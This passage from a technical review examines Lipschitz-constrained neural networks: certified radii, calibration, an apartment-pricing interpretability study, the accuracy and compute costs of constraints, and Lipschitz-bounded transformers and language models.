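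This seems to conflict with SNGP's low calibration error on corrupted photographs. Postels and colleagues overlook those results when they write that Liu and colleagues measured calibration only on familiar data. The two groups also mean different things by calibration. Suppose a network is right on 75% of images and reports 75% confidence for every one. Its calibration error is zero, but its confidence doesn't help a person find the wrong answers. Postels and colleagues' measure is closer to what a person needs, because it tests whether higher uncertainty goes with worse performance.

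### The certified radius as a warning

A Lipschitz network also provides a simpler signal, the certified radius. An input with a small radius may lie close to the boundary between two classes, where a mistake seems more likely. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), a longer paper on SNGP, treats an input's distances from this boundary and from the training data as equally important.

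If engineers use one Lipschitz bound for the whole network, however, the certified radius can't predict errors any better than the margin. The radius is the margin divided by √2 · L, and L is the same for every input, so both rank the inputs identically. Flagging the 5% of inputs with the smallest radii flags the same inputs as flagging the 5% with the smallest margins. The rankings can differ only if engineers compute a separate local bound for each input.

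A large radius can also be falsely reassuring. Take the line f(x) = 10x from earlier, with a threshold of 5, and suppose all the training inputs were between 0 and 1. An input of 100 gives an output of 1,000, which is 995 above the threshold, so no change smaller than 99.5 can flip its label. No training input has a radius above 0.5, so the input least like the training data has the largest radius. Van Amersfoort and colleagues saw the same pattern in an ordinary network trained on the half-moons. The network was confident everywhere except near the boundary.

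A certificate doesn't establish whether the label is right, so experiments are needed to find out how often small radii coincide with errors. A person could reasonably look more closely when the radius is small, but a large radius isn't a good reason to stop checking.

### Predicting the price of an apartment

Automatic warnings would matter less if people who could predict a model also noticed its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited through Mechanical Turk. They registered their hypotheses in advance so that they could not choose them to fit the results.

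Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a linear model. Some saw a model with two features, and its formula amounted to

price = $350,000 · bathrooms + $1,000 · square feet − $260,000

Other participants saw a model that used eight features, including the number of bedrooms and the distance to the subway. Within each group, half could see the model's weights and half could not. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment. The researchers chose ordinary apartments for which the two models gave the same price when rounded to the nearest $100,000, as on screen, so only the presentation differed.

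In the first experiment, 1,250 people practiced on ten apartments. For each, they saw the model's price, made their own estimate and then learned the actual price. For each of twelve new apartments, they then predicted the model's price, saw it and estimated the sale price themselves. A separate group made estimates without any model. The table shows the average results for the ten ordinary apartments among the twelve. Their average sale price was about $1.2 million.

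| Model shown | Error in predicting the model | Gap between own estimate and model | Error in estimating the sale price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

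People who could see the two-feature model were clearly the best at forward simulation. Those who could see the eight-feature model were the worst, behind even the people who saw no weights. Since the outputs were the same, these differences came from how the researchers presented the model, not from the shape of its function. The summary by Arora and colleagues mentioned earlier, that people could simulate a model with two features but not one with eight, needs qualifying, because even people who could see the short formula missed by 11% of the average price. That error suggests that many estimated instead of doing the arithmetic.

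Predicting the model better did not lead people to use it better. The researchers had expected participants to follow the visible two-feature model more closely than the hidden eight-feature one, but found no significant difference. All four groups would have made more accurate estimates of the ordinary apartments by copying the model.

### Visible models and uncorrected mistakes

The researchers used the last two apartments to test whether people would notice a large mistake. The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however small the apartment, so they chose apartments with too many bathrooms for their size. One was a real one-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment of 750 square feet, which had sold for $649,000 but which the two-feature model priced at $1.19 million. The other was an invented one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment of 726 square feet, which both models priced at about $1.5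 million.

People who could see the weights corrected these prices less well than people who could not, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. For the invented apartment, the groups with visible models estimated about $1.43 million on average, roughly $70,000 below the model's price, while the groups with hidden models estimated about $1.31 million, nearly $200,000 below it.

Results for the real apartment were less consistent. The four groups moved away from the model's price by similar amounts, but estimates from people with visible models were significantly further from the actual price. People who had no model made the most accurate estimates. They could tell that the apartment was worth less than the model's price, so seeing that price probably raised the other groups' estimates.

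Three more experiments tested when this happens. The table shows whether people who could see the model corrected its prediction for the three-bathroom apartment less than people who couldn't.

| Experiment | Participants | What came before the final estimate | Weaker correction with visible models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Predicting the model's price | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | The same, with all prices divided by ten | Yes |
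| 3 | 1,000 | Estimating all twelve prices before seeing the model | No clear difference |
| 4, no warning | 397 | Seeing the model's price only | Yes |
| 4, with warning | 403 | Seeing the model's price and a message that the apartment might be an outlier | No clear difference |

Seeing the model's weights therefore made people worse at correcting its mistakes in experiments 1 and 2, and in the half of experiment 4 that gave no warning. The effects were modest. Judging by the reported test statistics, the difference was about 0.2 standard deviations in experiment 1 and between 0.3 and 0.4 in the other two.

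In the third experiment, the researchers also told some people that the prices came from a human expert. This made no significant difference to how closely they followed the prices.

### Information overload and the outlier message

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that people who could see the model's internals paid less attention to the apartment itself because there was too much on the screen. They describe this overload as competition for visual attention, not the strain of holding numbers in memory. In the third experiment, people studied every apartment before the model appeared, so they were more likely to have noticed the unusual ones.

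Predicting the model's price may also have made people's final estimates somewhat worse. In the first two experiments, people saw their prediction of the model's price while making their final estimate. Those who could see the two-feature formula predicted the model's excessive price more accurately, so the figure they saw was higher. People whose model was hidden predicted a lower price, and they seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout.

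The fourth experiment tested these explanations by dropping the prediction step. It used only the two-feature model and added a second invented apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. Without a warning about possible outliers, people who saw the model's weights still corrected its errors on both apartments less than people who didn't, so having to predict the model can't be the whole explanation. The warning improved correction in both groups, and more so among people who saw the weights.

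| Apartment and model's price | Visible, no warning | Hidden, no warning | Visible, with warning | Hidden, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet, $1.5 million | $1.43 million | $1.32 million | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 350 square feet, $1.1 million | $1.03 million | $0.92 million | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

These results fit the overload explanation but don't prove it. The researchers didn't record what people looked at or thought about. People may instead have trusted the price more because they could see where it came from, and the message may have weakened that trust. In the first experiment, but not the second, people with the visible two-feature model reported slightly more confidence in its prices than people with the hidden eight-feature model. People who saw all eight weights did worse, which supports the overload explanation, but the researchers noticed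 that pattern only after the fact.

People who received the warning still corrected the model poorly. On average, they valued the 350-square-foot apartment at well over $800,000, although the real two-bathroom apartment, which was more than twice as large, sold for $649,000.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to produce such warnings, which is essentially what SNGP and DDU do. An apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms is far from most of the training data, so a detector based on distance should flag it. But the experiment's warnings were better than a real detector's would be, because the researchers had chosen the unusual apartments and knew that the model overpriced them. Real detectors raise false alarms, and people might learn to ignore the warnings. The researchers also suggest asking people for their own estimate before they see the model, which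 requires no detector.

People can therefore predict a model well and still miss its mistakes. Those who saw the two-feature formula best predicted the model's output on ordinary apartments, but they were no better than others at catching its worst errors and often did worse. The experiments tested members of the public on one kind of model in a short session, and participants never learned the true price of an unusual apartment during practice. In Bansal and colleagues' study, participants did see when their AI system failed and could learn the pattern of its failures.

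A simple formula still helps someone who is looking for a model's failures. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues read the model's weights and saw that it added $350,000 per bathroom, which was too much when nothing else changed. They then added bathrooms to invent apartments that the model would overprice.

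## What the constraints cost in accuracy and computation

When constraints make a model less accurate, they can also make it harder to predict, because people who expect the right answer will predict its output correctly less often. Constraints can also lengthen training and stop a model from responding to small but important differences between inputs.

### Measured costs

Reported accuracy losses range from almost nothing for models of financial data to more than 10 percentage points for large image classifiers. Two versions of a very large 1-Lipschitz network from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) have the lowest ImageNet accuracies in the table.

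AUC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen bad risk above a randomly chosen good one. The squared errors are scaled so that always guessing the average scores about 1. The percentages are accuracy on unperturbed inputs.

| Method | Data | Without it | With it | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped line for the sigmoid (Dervovic and colleagues, 2024) | Credit and bankruptcy | – | AUC lower by 0.000 to 0.003 | No retraining |
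| ExpO (Plumb and colleagues, 2019) | House prices | Error 0.14 | Error 0.15 | Minutes on a desktop processor |
| ExpO | Red wine quality | Error 0.65 | Error 0.64 | Same |
| ExpO | Song release years | Error 0.583 | Error 0.557 | Same |
| Sparse last layer (Wong and colleagues, 2021) | ImageNet | 74.0% | 72.2% | Hours on one GPU |
| Sparse last layer | Places, 10 classes | 83.3% | 77.4% | – |
| Adversarial training (same study) | ImageNet | 74.0% | 61.2% | – |
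| 1-Lipschitz network (Serrurier and colleagues, 2022) | Cats and dogs | 98% | 96% | 3 to 6 times longer training |
| 1-Lipschitz network | ImageNet | 75% | 67% | Same |
| 1-Lipschitz network, twice the parameters | ImageNet | 75% | 70% | – |
| LipNeXt, trained for a radius of 0.14 (Hu and colleagues, 2026) | ImageNet | None reported | 57.0% | 18 minutes per pass on eight H100 GPUs |
| LipNeXt, trained for a radius of 1 | ImageNet | None reported | 41.0% | Same |

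AUC is a lenient test of the clipped line because it depends only on how a model ranks applicants, and clipping preserves the ranking except among those whose risk becomes exactly 0 or 1. The probabilities lost more accuracy than the ranking did. Dervovic and colleagues report that the average gap between predicted and actual risk grew by about 0.005, and the largest gap in any group by about 0.03.

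The clipped line also loses little accuracy because it replaces only the last step. It keeps the curves or series of steps that the better models in that comparison first use to transform each feature. Those models had an AUC within about 0.02 of XGBoost, a strong method that combines many decision trees. A logistic regression on the raw features scored 0.34 lower than XGBoost, but much of that gap is probably because it could use only non-negative weights.

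ExpO had little effect on accuracy. Error rose on only one of the seven regression datasets, house prices, and only the improvement on the song data was statistically significant. With the one-dimensional version, error on the communities data rose from 0.49 to 0.55.

How much accuracy a model loses with a sparse last layer depends partly on how sparse engineers make it. Wong and colleagues picked the sparsest layer whose accuracy stayed within 5% of the best on validation data. For one classifier of insulting comments, sparsity raised accuracy from 72.7% to 77.1%. Adversarial training reduced accuracy far more than sparsity did. The adversarially trained ImageNet network in their user study had clearer features but misclassified about 39% of images, compared with 26% for an ordinary network.

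On ImageNet, Serrurier and colleagues' 1-Lipschitz networks had an error rate of 33%, about a third higher than the 25% of ordinary networks. They call the accuracy of the two comparable, which is generous for ImageNet. On cats and dogs, the constraint lowered accuracy by only two points, but this doubled the number of errors.

### The record for certified accuracy on ImageNet

Clean accuracy doesn't measure how much stability a constraint adds. **Certified accuracy** is the share of test images that a network labels correctly with a certified radius of at least some chosen distance. LipNeXt appears to hold the ImageNet record among Lipschitz networks as of late 2026. Its largest version has 2 billion parameters, about 80 times as many as the ResNet-50 design that Serrurier and colleagues used.

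| Network | Clean, radius 0.14 | Certified, radius 0.14 | Clean, radius 1 | Certified, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
| BRONet with generated images | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| LipNeXt, 1 billion parameters | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Hu and colleagues report a 3-point gain in certified accuracy at the smaller radius. The gain is only half a point over BRONet trained with extra, computer-generated images, though LipNeXt was trained without such images. The gain at a radius of 1 is much larger.

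These radii are tiny by human standards. A 224-by-224-pixel image in three colours has 150,528 numbers. A Euclidean distance of 0.14, spread evenly over all of them, changes each by less than a tenth of a step on the usual 255-step brightness scale, and a distance of 1 changes each by about two-thirds of a step. Even at 0.14, LipNeXt can guarantee a correct and stable label for only two images in five.

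*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to certify images, randomized smoothing, which gives an image the label that wins a vote over many noisy copies of it. This works with any classifier, but its guarantees are only probabilistic. Each answer also takes many runs of the network, while a Lipschitz network needs only one.

### Why the constraint itself doesn't limit the boundary

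A slowly changing function can still draw an intricate boundary between classes, so the constraint itself isn't to blame for the lost accuracy, as Béthune and colleagues (2022) show in *Pay attention to your loss*. Take any boundary between two classes, and let f(x) be the distance from x to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Moving x by some distance changes f(x) by at most that distance, so f is 1-Lipschitz. Its sign gives the same labels as the original classifier. If the two classes are separated by a gap, some 1-Lipschitz function therefore classifies every example correctly.

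A real network also has to be able to approximate that function. Brau and colleagues review proofs that 1-Lipschitz networks can if they use GroupSort, or ReLU with skip connections. The proofs cover networks with a single output. Nobody has yet proved the same for several outputs that share one limit, the usual arrangement for a classifier with many classes.

### The loss and the margin

Even if a suitable function exists, minimizing the loss may produce a different one. Suppose nine examples of class A are at 0 on a line and one example of class B is at 0.2. Positive scores mean A and negative scores mean B. A 1-Lipschitz score can fall by at most 0.2 between the two positions.

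If engineers penalize any example that scores less than 0.1 on the correct side of zero, the function 0.1 − x avoids every penalty and classifies all ten examples correctly. If they demand a margin of 1 instead, no 1-Lipschitz function can achieve this for both classes. The total penalty is then lowest for 1 − x, which gives the nine A examples their full margin but misclassifies the only example of the rarer class, B, with a score of 0.8. Both functions have the same slope, so the error is due to the margin the engineers demanded.

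LipNeXt shows the same trade-off on a large scale. The two versions with 2 billion parameters have the same design and Lipschitz constant, but Hu and colleagues trained one for a radius of 0.14 and the other for a radius of 1. The second was 16 points less accurate on clean images. This also helps explain how Serrurier and colleagues could reach 70% with a far smaller network, since a 1-Lipschitz network can be accurate while its margins, and so its certified radii, are close to zero.

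Cross-entropy, the most common training loss, has no explicit margin, but the Lipschitz constant affects it much as a margin would. Suppose two images from different classes lie a distance of 1 apart, and a classifier with two scores has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The gap between the scores can change by at most √2 from one image to the other. If that change is split evenly between the images, the correct class leads by at most 0.71 on each, which corresponds to a probability of 67% and a loss of 0.40. Training can still reduce the average loss by enlarging the margins of easy images like these, at the expense of harder ones. With a constant of 32, the lead could be 22.6 and the loss almost zero, so training can focus on the hard images.

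*LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 1-Lipschitz network was much less accurate than a 32-Lipschitz one. Multiplying the first network's scores by 32 would make it 32-Lipschitz without changing any labels, so the difference must come from training. Many engineers keep the constant at 1 and divide the scores by a small number, the temperature, before computing the loss, which is equivalent to raising the constant. Brau and colleagues report that a higher temperature improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy.

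### Fitting noisy data smoothly

Network size matters as well. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting noisy data smoothly takes far more parameters than fitting it at all. Let n be the number of training examples, d the number of values in each input, and p the number of parameters. If a network fits the training data more closely than the noise in the labels would allow an honest predictor to, then, up to constants and logarithms,

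Lipschitz constant ≥ √(n · d / p)

About n parameters can be enough to fit n examples, but also keeping the Lipschitz constant near 1 takes about n · d, where d is the number of input dimensions. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs with d = 3,072, so n · d is about 154 million. A model that fits them with 1.5 million parameters would need a Lipschitz constant of at least about 10, and one with 50,000 parameters would need at least about 55.

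The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The labels contain real noise, meaning that part of the output can't be predicted from the input.
- The inputs are spread out in many dimensions in such a way that any Lipschitz function is nearly constant over most of them. Points drawn from a Gaussian distribution or from the surface of a sphere have this property, and so do mixtures of a limited number of such clusters. The theorem scales inputs to a length of about 1.
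- The parameters have bounded size, and a small change in them changes the function only slightly. This rules out artificial constructions that pack a huge amount of information into a single parameter.

The proof is a counting argument. The output of a function with Lipschitz constant L varies by only about L/√d over most inputs, so if the function is chosen before anyone sees the labels, the chance that it follows the noise in n labels is roughly e^(−n·d/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions. One of them is likely to follow the noise only if p is at least about n·d/L², and rearranging gives the bound.

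The figures for CIFAR-10 are only rough. Photographs vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, so the effective d is smaller. A constant of 1 is also a looser limit when distance is measured in ordinary pixel values, because most images then have a norm much larger than 1. More importantly, the theorem is about fitting noise in the training data. A network that doesn't fit the noise can have a small constant and still label new images well, so the theorem doesn't limit accuracy.

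It does suggest that smooth networks should benefit from being large, and LipNeXt did. In Hu and colleagues' tests on 400 of the ImageNet classes, making the network four times as wide raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Depth helped less, and going from 64 to 128 layers left certified accuracy about the same.

### The need for more data

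Larger networks can also overfit, especially at large radii. On CIFAR-10, increasing LipNeXt from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0%, but certified accuracy at a radius of 0.42 fell from 45.9% to 43.3%. Adding generated images to the training set raised the larger network's clean accuracy to 88.2% and its certified accuracy at a radius of 0.14 from 73.2% to 79.2%. With 512 million parameters and the generated images, LipNeXt reached 92.7% clean and 81.7% certified accuracy. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Liu and colleagues compared with SNGP had a clean accuracy of 96.0%, about three points higher.

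More training data raises certified accuracy, but with diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement by Prach and Lampert in which each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5 points. At that rate, a gain of 15 points would take eight times as much data.

Adversarial training takes even more computation. The best CIFAR-10 result that Brau and colleagues cite, from Bartoldson and colleagues, is 74% accuracy under attack, without a guarantee. It took 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that accuracy under attack would level off at about 90%, and that reaching that level would take around 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many.

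### Training time

Serrurier and colleagues' networks took three to six times as long to train as ordinary ones, but about the same time to run. Training is slower because an orthogonal layer has to recompute its matrix whenever the weights change. Once training ends, engineers can store the finished matrix and use it like any other.

Newer methods have removed most of this overhead. *Orthogonium* (2026) describes a software library whose orthogonal convolution takes at most 13% longer than a plain one on ImageNet, with 256 images per training step. Large batches reduce the relative overhead because the layer computes its matrix once per step, regardless of batch size.

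Hu and colleagues avoid the repeated conversion. Their training procedure starts with orthogonal matrices and rotates each one slightly at every step, which keeps it very nearly orthogonal. This adds at most five matrix multiplications per update. They also replace convolutions with shifting some features to neighbouring positions, which can't stretch distances. As a result, LipNeXt with 1 billion parameters takes 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet on eight H100 GPUs, while BRONet with 86 million takes 10.5 minutes. The main computational demand now comes from the size of the network, since LipNeXt has much lower clean accuracy than an ordinary ResNet-50 even with 2 billion parameters.

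Some of these shortcuts could invalidate the guarantee. LipNeXt uses low-precision arithmetic and an approximate formula for rotating its matrices, and corrects the accumulated drift only once per pass through the data. Brau and colleagues point out that the Lipschitz constant is then only as reliable as the arithmetic throughout training. They also warn that stopping power iteration early underestimates the spectral norm and so exaggerates the certified radius. They cite a demonstration in which flawed software certified a model on 98.42% of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded.

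Penalties on non-linearity have their own overheads, such as the fourfold slowdown that Mehrpanah and colleagues reported for image networks.

### Small differences that matter

A model can keep its accuracy and still lose information that a person needs. In the example of two images a distance of 1 apart, a 1-Lipschitz classifier can label both correctly but can't be more than 67% confident in both, even if both labels are obvious. Chiron and colleagues argue that a low constant forces this under-confidence wherever the true probabilities change sharply over a short distance. A person who relied on the model only when it was at least 80% confident would then overrule it on images it gets right.

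Their method, LiST, adjusts the constraint until confidence matches accuracy. After each pass through the training data, it finds the temperature T that best corrects the network's confidence on held-out images, then divides the Lipschitz constant by T. This tightens the constraint when the network is over-confident (T above 1) and loosens it when the network is under-confident. Training runs that started from four different constants all settled on the same value. The best constant can't be found by rescaling the scores of a trained network. Multiplying the 1-Lipschitz network's scores by 1.85 calibrated it best, but among networks trained under a range of constants, calibration was best at about 32. Chiron and colleagues attribute most of this difference to the 1-Lipschitz network's lower accuracy, which warrants less confidence.

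A large certified radius also rules out sensitivity to fine detail, like the faint speck on a medical scan described earlier. If two images have different labels and each has a certified radius of 1, they must be at least 2 apart. Two greyscale scans that differ only in three pixels, black in one and white in the other, are √3 (about 1.73) apart, so no classifier can give them different labels and certify both at radius 1.

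The clipped line loses sensitivity at the extremes instead. Dervovic and colleagues advise against it where the difference between a 97% and a 99.99% risk matters, since both become 100%. Engineers can lengthen the sloping part of the line so that fewer risks reach the limits, but the line then follows the original curve less closely.

### From small tables to large models

The constraints reduced accuracy only slightly on tabular data, partly because even the ordinary networks explained little of the variation. The ordinary network explained only about 35% of the variation in wine quality (an error of 0.65) and about 28% on the music data. When most of the variation is noise, or depends on things that nobody recorded, a nearly linear function can do about as well as an elaborate one. People also chose the features, such as a wine's acidity or an applicant's debt, for their relevance to the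 answer. In the LHCb experiment, where physicists chose the inputs, small networks with and without a tight bound performed identically under normal conditions.

An image classifier needs a lot of non-linearity to construct its own features from pixels. A single pixel's brightness is almost no evidence of whether a photograph shows a dog, so a formula that is nearly linear in the pixels across realistic changes would classify poorly. Wong and colleagues could make the last layer sparse with a loss of two points of accuracy on ImageNet because the earlier layers, which remained as non-linear as before, had already produced 2,048 useful features.

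Some methods are also impractical at this size. In every pass through the data, ExpO would need at least 150,528 extra runs of the network for each 224-by-224 colour photograph, one for each value in the image. Each photograph would then also need a fit that takes on the order of 10¹⁵ operations.

The constraint is also harder to satisfy when there are many classes, because every class needs a margin over all the others. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same number of training photographs at the same size, but CIFAR-100 divides them among ten times as many classes. Trained partly on generated images, the largest LipNeXt reached 92.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 63.6% on CIFAR-100. Ordinary networks also find CIFAR-100 harder, so the constraint doesn't explain the whole drop. Hu and colleagues didn't train an unconstrained network of the same design and size, so the exact loss of accuracy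 from the constraint at 2 billion parameters is unknown.

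## Language models

A language model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text. Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose standard attention has no Lipschitz bound that holds for every input. To give a transformer such a bound, engineers have to change its design as well as limit its weights. Even then, the bound is hard for a person to use, because a small change to the model's input may greatly change what the text means.

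### Training a transformer under a bound

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, kept transformers within a known Lipschitz bound throughout training. They removed layer normalization and scaled attention down so that its constant is at most 1 when its inputs have a size of 1. They also replaced the sum in each skip connection with a weighted average:

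new x = (1 − 1/N) · x + (1/N) · block(x)

Here N is the number of such connections. If the block has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so does the average, which avoids the per-block doubling described earlier.

They also had to stop the weights from growing, and their success depended on the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into weight changes. The usual choice, AdamW, makes updates whose spectral norm can vary. The newer Muon optimizer makes updates whose spectral norm is never larger than the learning rate η. This turns weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, into a strict limit. If the decay strength is λ, a matrix with norm w has a norm of at most

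w · (1 − λη) + η

after one step. The shrinkage and the growth balance when w = 1/λ, so a matrix that starts below that norm stays below it. With λ = 0.1 and η = 0.02, a matrix that has reached a norm of 10 loses 0.02 to decay and gains at most 0.02 from the update.

Newhouse and colleagues also designed the spectral soft cap, a more selective method for Muon. Spectral normalization divides all of a matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches different directions, by the same number. The soft cap replaces each singular value s with s − αs³, then replaces the result t with t + αt³. With α = 0.1, this reduces a singular value of 1 to 0.973 but leaves one of 0.1 practically unchanged. The training procedure chooses α at each step so that the cap cancels the largest increase Muon could have caused.

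The researchers compared optimizers and constraints by training 1,600 small image classifiers and 800 small transformers. With both weight decay and spectral normalization, Muon achieved lower error and a lower Lipschitz bound than AdamW. Two of the image classifiers had about 45% accuracy, but the one trained with Muon and the soft cap had a bound of 15, and the one trained with AdamW and weight decay had a bound of 7,619. The Muon classifier also kept more of its accuracy under attack.

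Small transformers could meet a strict Lipschitz bound without obviously performing worse. One with a bound below 2 learned to predict the next character of Shakespeare's text with 60% accuracy. Its loss was 1.29, lower than the 1.47 of a published unconstrained model, though Newhouse and colleagues warn that the unconstrained model's developers may not have tuned it carefully.

The results were much worse for transformers with 145 million parameters, which predicted the next token of text from the internet.

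| Network | Lipschitz bound | Next-token accuracy | Loss | Largest internal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained baseline | None | 39.4% | 3.28 | 148,480 |
| Weight norms up to 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 5.05 | 14 |
| Weight norms up to 8, soft cap | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 3.57 | 292 |
| Weight norms up to 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 3.28 | 160 |
| LipsFormer, weights unconstrained | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% | 4.13 | 61 |

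A loss of 3.28 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among about 27 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 5.05 to a choice among about 156. The network that matched the baseline also needed four times as much training text.

### What the bounds guarantee

The figure of 10²⁶⁴ is an upper limit on the network's sensitivity, not a measurement of it. It is so large because the calculation multiplies worst cases across blocks, like the product rule described earlier. Suppose a transformer has 24 blocks, each containing two matrices with norms of 16. Each block could stretch a change by 16 · 16 = 256, so each weighted average multiplies the bound by 23/24 + 256/24, or 11.6. Over 24 blocks, the bound grows by a factor of more than 10²⁵. Attention can add far more, because its bound grows with the size of its inputs, and the calculation has to use the largest inputs the weights allow.

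The network almost certainly operates far from this worst case. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest internal value was 160, about a thousandth of the baseline's. But the size of these values doesn't measure how much the output would change if someone edited the text, and Newhouse and colleagues did not calculate a tighter bound.

A Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴ is too loose to help a person predict a model's output, because it allows an input change of 10⁻²⁶⁰ to change the output by 10,000.

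Even the bound of 10 doesn't rule out a different next word after a small change in the input. It limits the root mean square of the changes in the scores of all possible next tokens, which is the square root of the average squared change. If the input changes by 0.01, the root mean square can reach 0.1. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, if only one token's score changes, that score could rise by 0.1 · √50,000, or about 22, which would multiply the token's odds by more than a billion.

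### Newer theory and a Lipschitz-based optimizer

Part of the accuracy gap may come from the design rather than the bound. In *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026) separate a transformer's input into a query, such as the current token, and the context around it. They build each layer as a small downhill step on a convex (bowl-shaped) function, because such steps never move two points further apart. For example, on the bowl x²/2, a step of size η takes x to (1 − η) · x, so the distance between two points does not grow as long as η is between 0 and 2. The transformer is 1-Lipschitz in the query and has a finite Lipschitz constant in the context, however many tokens the context contains.

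Furuya and colleagues prove that these transformers can approximate any single-output function that obeys the same two limits, provided the inputs stay within a fixed region. They prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them or that a function within those limits predicts text well.

In November 2026, Jia, Zhang and colleagues used Lipschitz control for a different purpose in *Scaling Makes It Possible*. They fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.2 on English scrambled by fixed or random rules. Their Lipschitz-Optimizer follows each ordinary update with a penalty on large weights, a cap on the singular values and a pull back towards the starting weights. It got as far in 200 steps as the usual optimizer did in 500. It also lowered perplexity, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token, by 4% to 7% on six scrambled languages.

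The pull towards the starting weights may have contributed as much to these gains as the cap, since the main comparison applies all the changes together. Jia and colleagues were studying how well models learn, so they report perplexity and training speed rather than a Lipschitz constant for the finished model, and they did not try to predict its output.

### What counts as a small change in text

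Lipschitz bounds for language models apply to token embeddings. Distance between embeddings differs from distance in meaning, much as pixel distance differs from perceived similarity. "The patient may take aspirin" and "The patient may not take aspirin" differ by one word but give opposite advice. "Aspirin is fine for her" shares only one word with the first sentence but gives the same advice. A good model has to respond very differently to the first two sentences and almost identically to the first and third.

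Word order matters too. Jia and colleagues give the example of "The earth revolves around the sun" and "The sun revolves around the earth", which contain the same words.

The distance between two texts also depends on how engineers combine the distances between their tokens. Newhouse and colleagues use the distance for the token that changed most, so replacing one word in a document can count as much as replacing all of them. Furuya and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that tokens must move to turn one text into the other. By that measure, replacing a single word in a long document adds very little distance.

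Suppose that adding "not" to a 1,000-token document moves it by 0.001 on this average measure, and that the probability of answering "yes" should fall from 95% to 5%. The logarithm of the odds then has to fall by 5.9, which requires a Lipschitz constant of at least 5,900. A model with a constant of 10 could change the log-odds by only 0.01, so it would give practically the same answer with or without the word "not". (The distance would be larger if the embeddings also recorded each token's position, since an added word shifts all the later ones.)

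Text also changes in discrete steps. If the two closest token embeddings are 0.5 apart, a certified radius of 0.3 doesn't cover any token replacement. Near-linearity has a similar problem, because a linear formula can predict the effect of halving an applicant's debt, but a word such as "not" can only be added whole.

People can predict a model's answers much better after some changes of wording than after others. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 people saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a related one. They were right 82% of the time when the new question replaced a word such as "all" with "some", and 76% when it replaced a key term with a similar one. When the new question reversed an assumption of the first, they were right only 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

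Many participants expected GPT-4 to repeat its first answer. This guess worked well when the two questions were close in meaning. Lipschitz control might make it right more often, but people had the most trouble with questions that changed a critical condition, where a good model may need to change its answer. GPT-4's explanations raised participants' overall accuracy only from 61% to 63%, but raised their average confidence from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale.

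### How people generalize from a model's answers

In everyday use, people also have to judge whether a model that has answered one question well can answer a different one. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) point out in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* that mistakes in this judgment can make a more capable model less useful. Suppose one model can answer only arithmetic questions, while another can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. A person who learns the first model's limits will use it only for arithmetic and get no errors. The same person may decide that the second model is good at all mathematics and ask it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, in which case a third of its answers will be wrong.

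Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 examples of such judgments, covering 79 kinds of task, from law to tracking objects. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise their estimate. Participants did not revise it for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that were likely to prompt a revision.

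A fine-tuned BERT model predicted which pairs changed people's minds with an AUC of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. Its predictions suggest that people revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%).

Vafa and colleagues then measured how well these expectations fitted eight language models. For each question, let y be 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let b be the person's estimate that it will be right. The score is

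y · b + α · (1 − y) · (1 − b)

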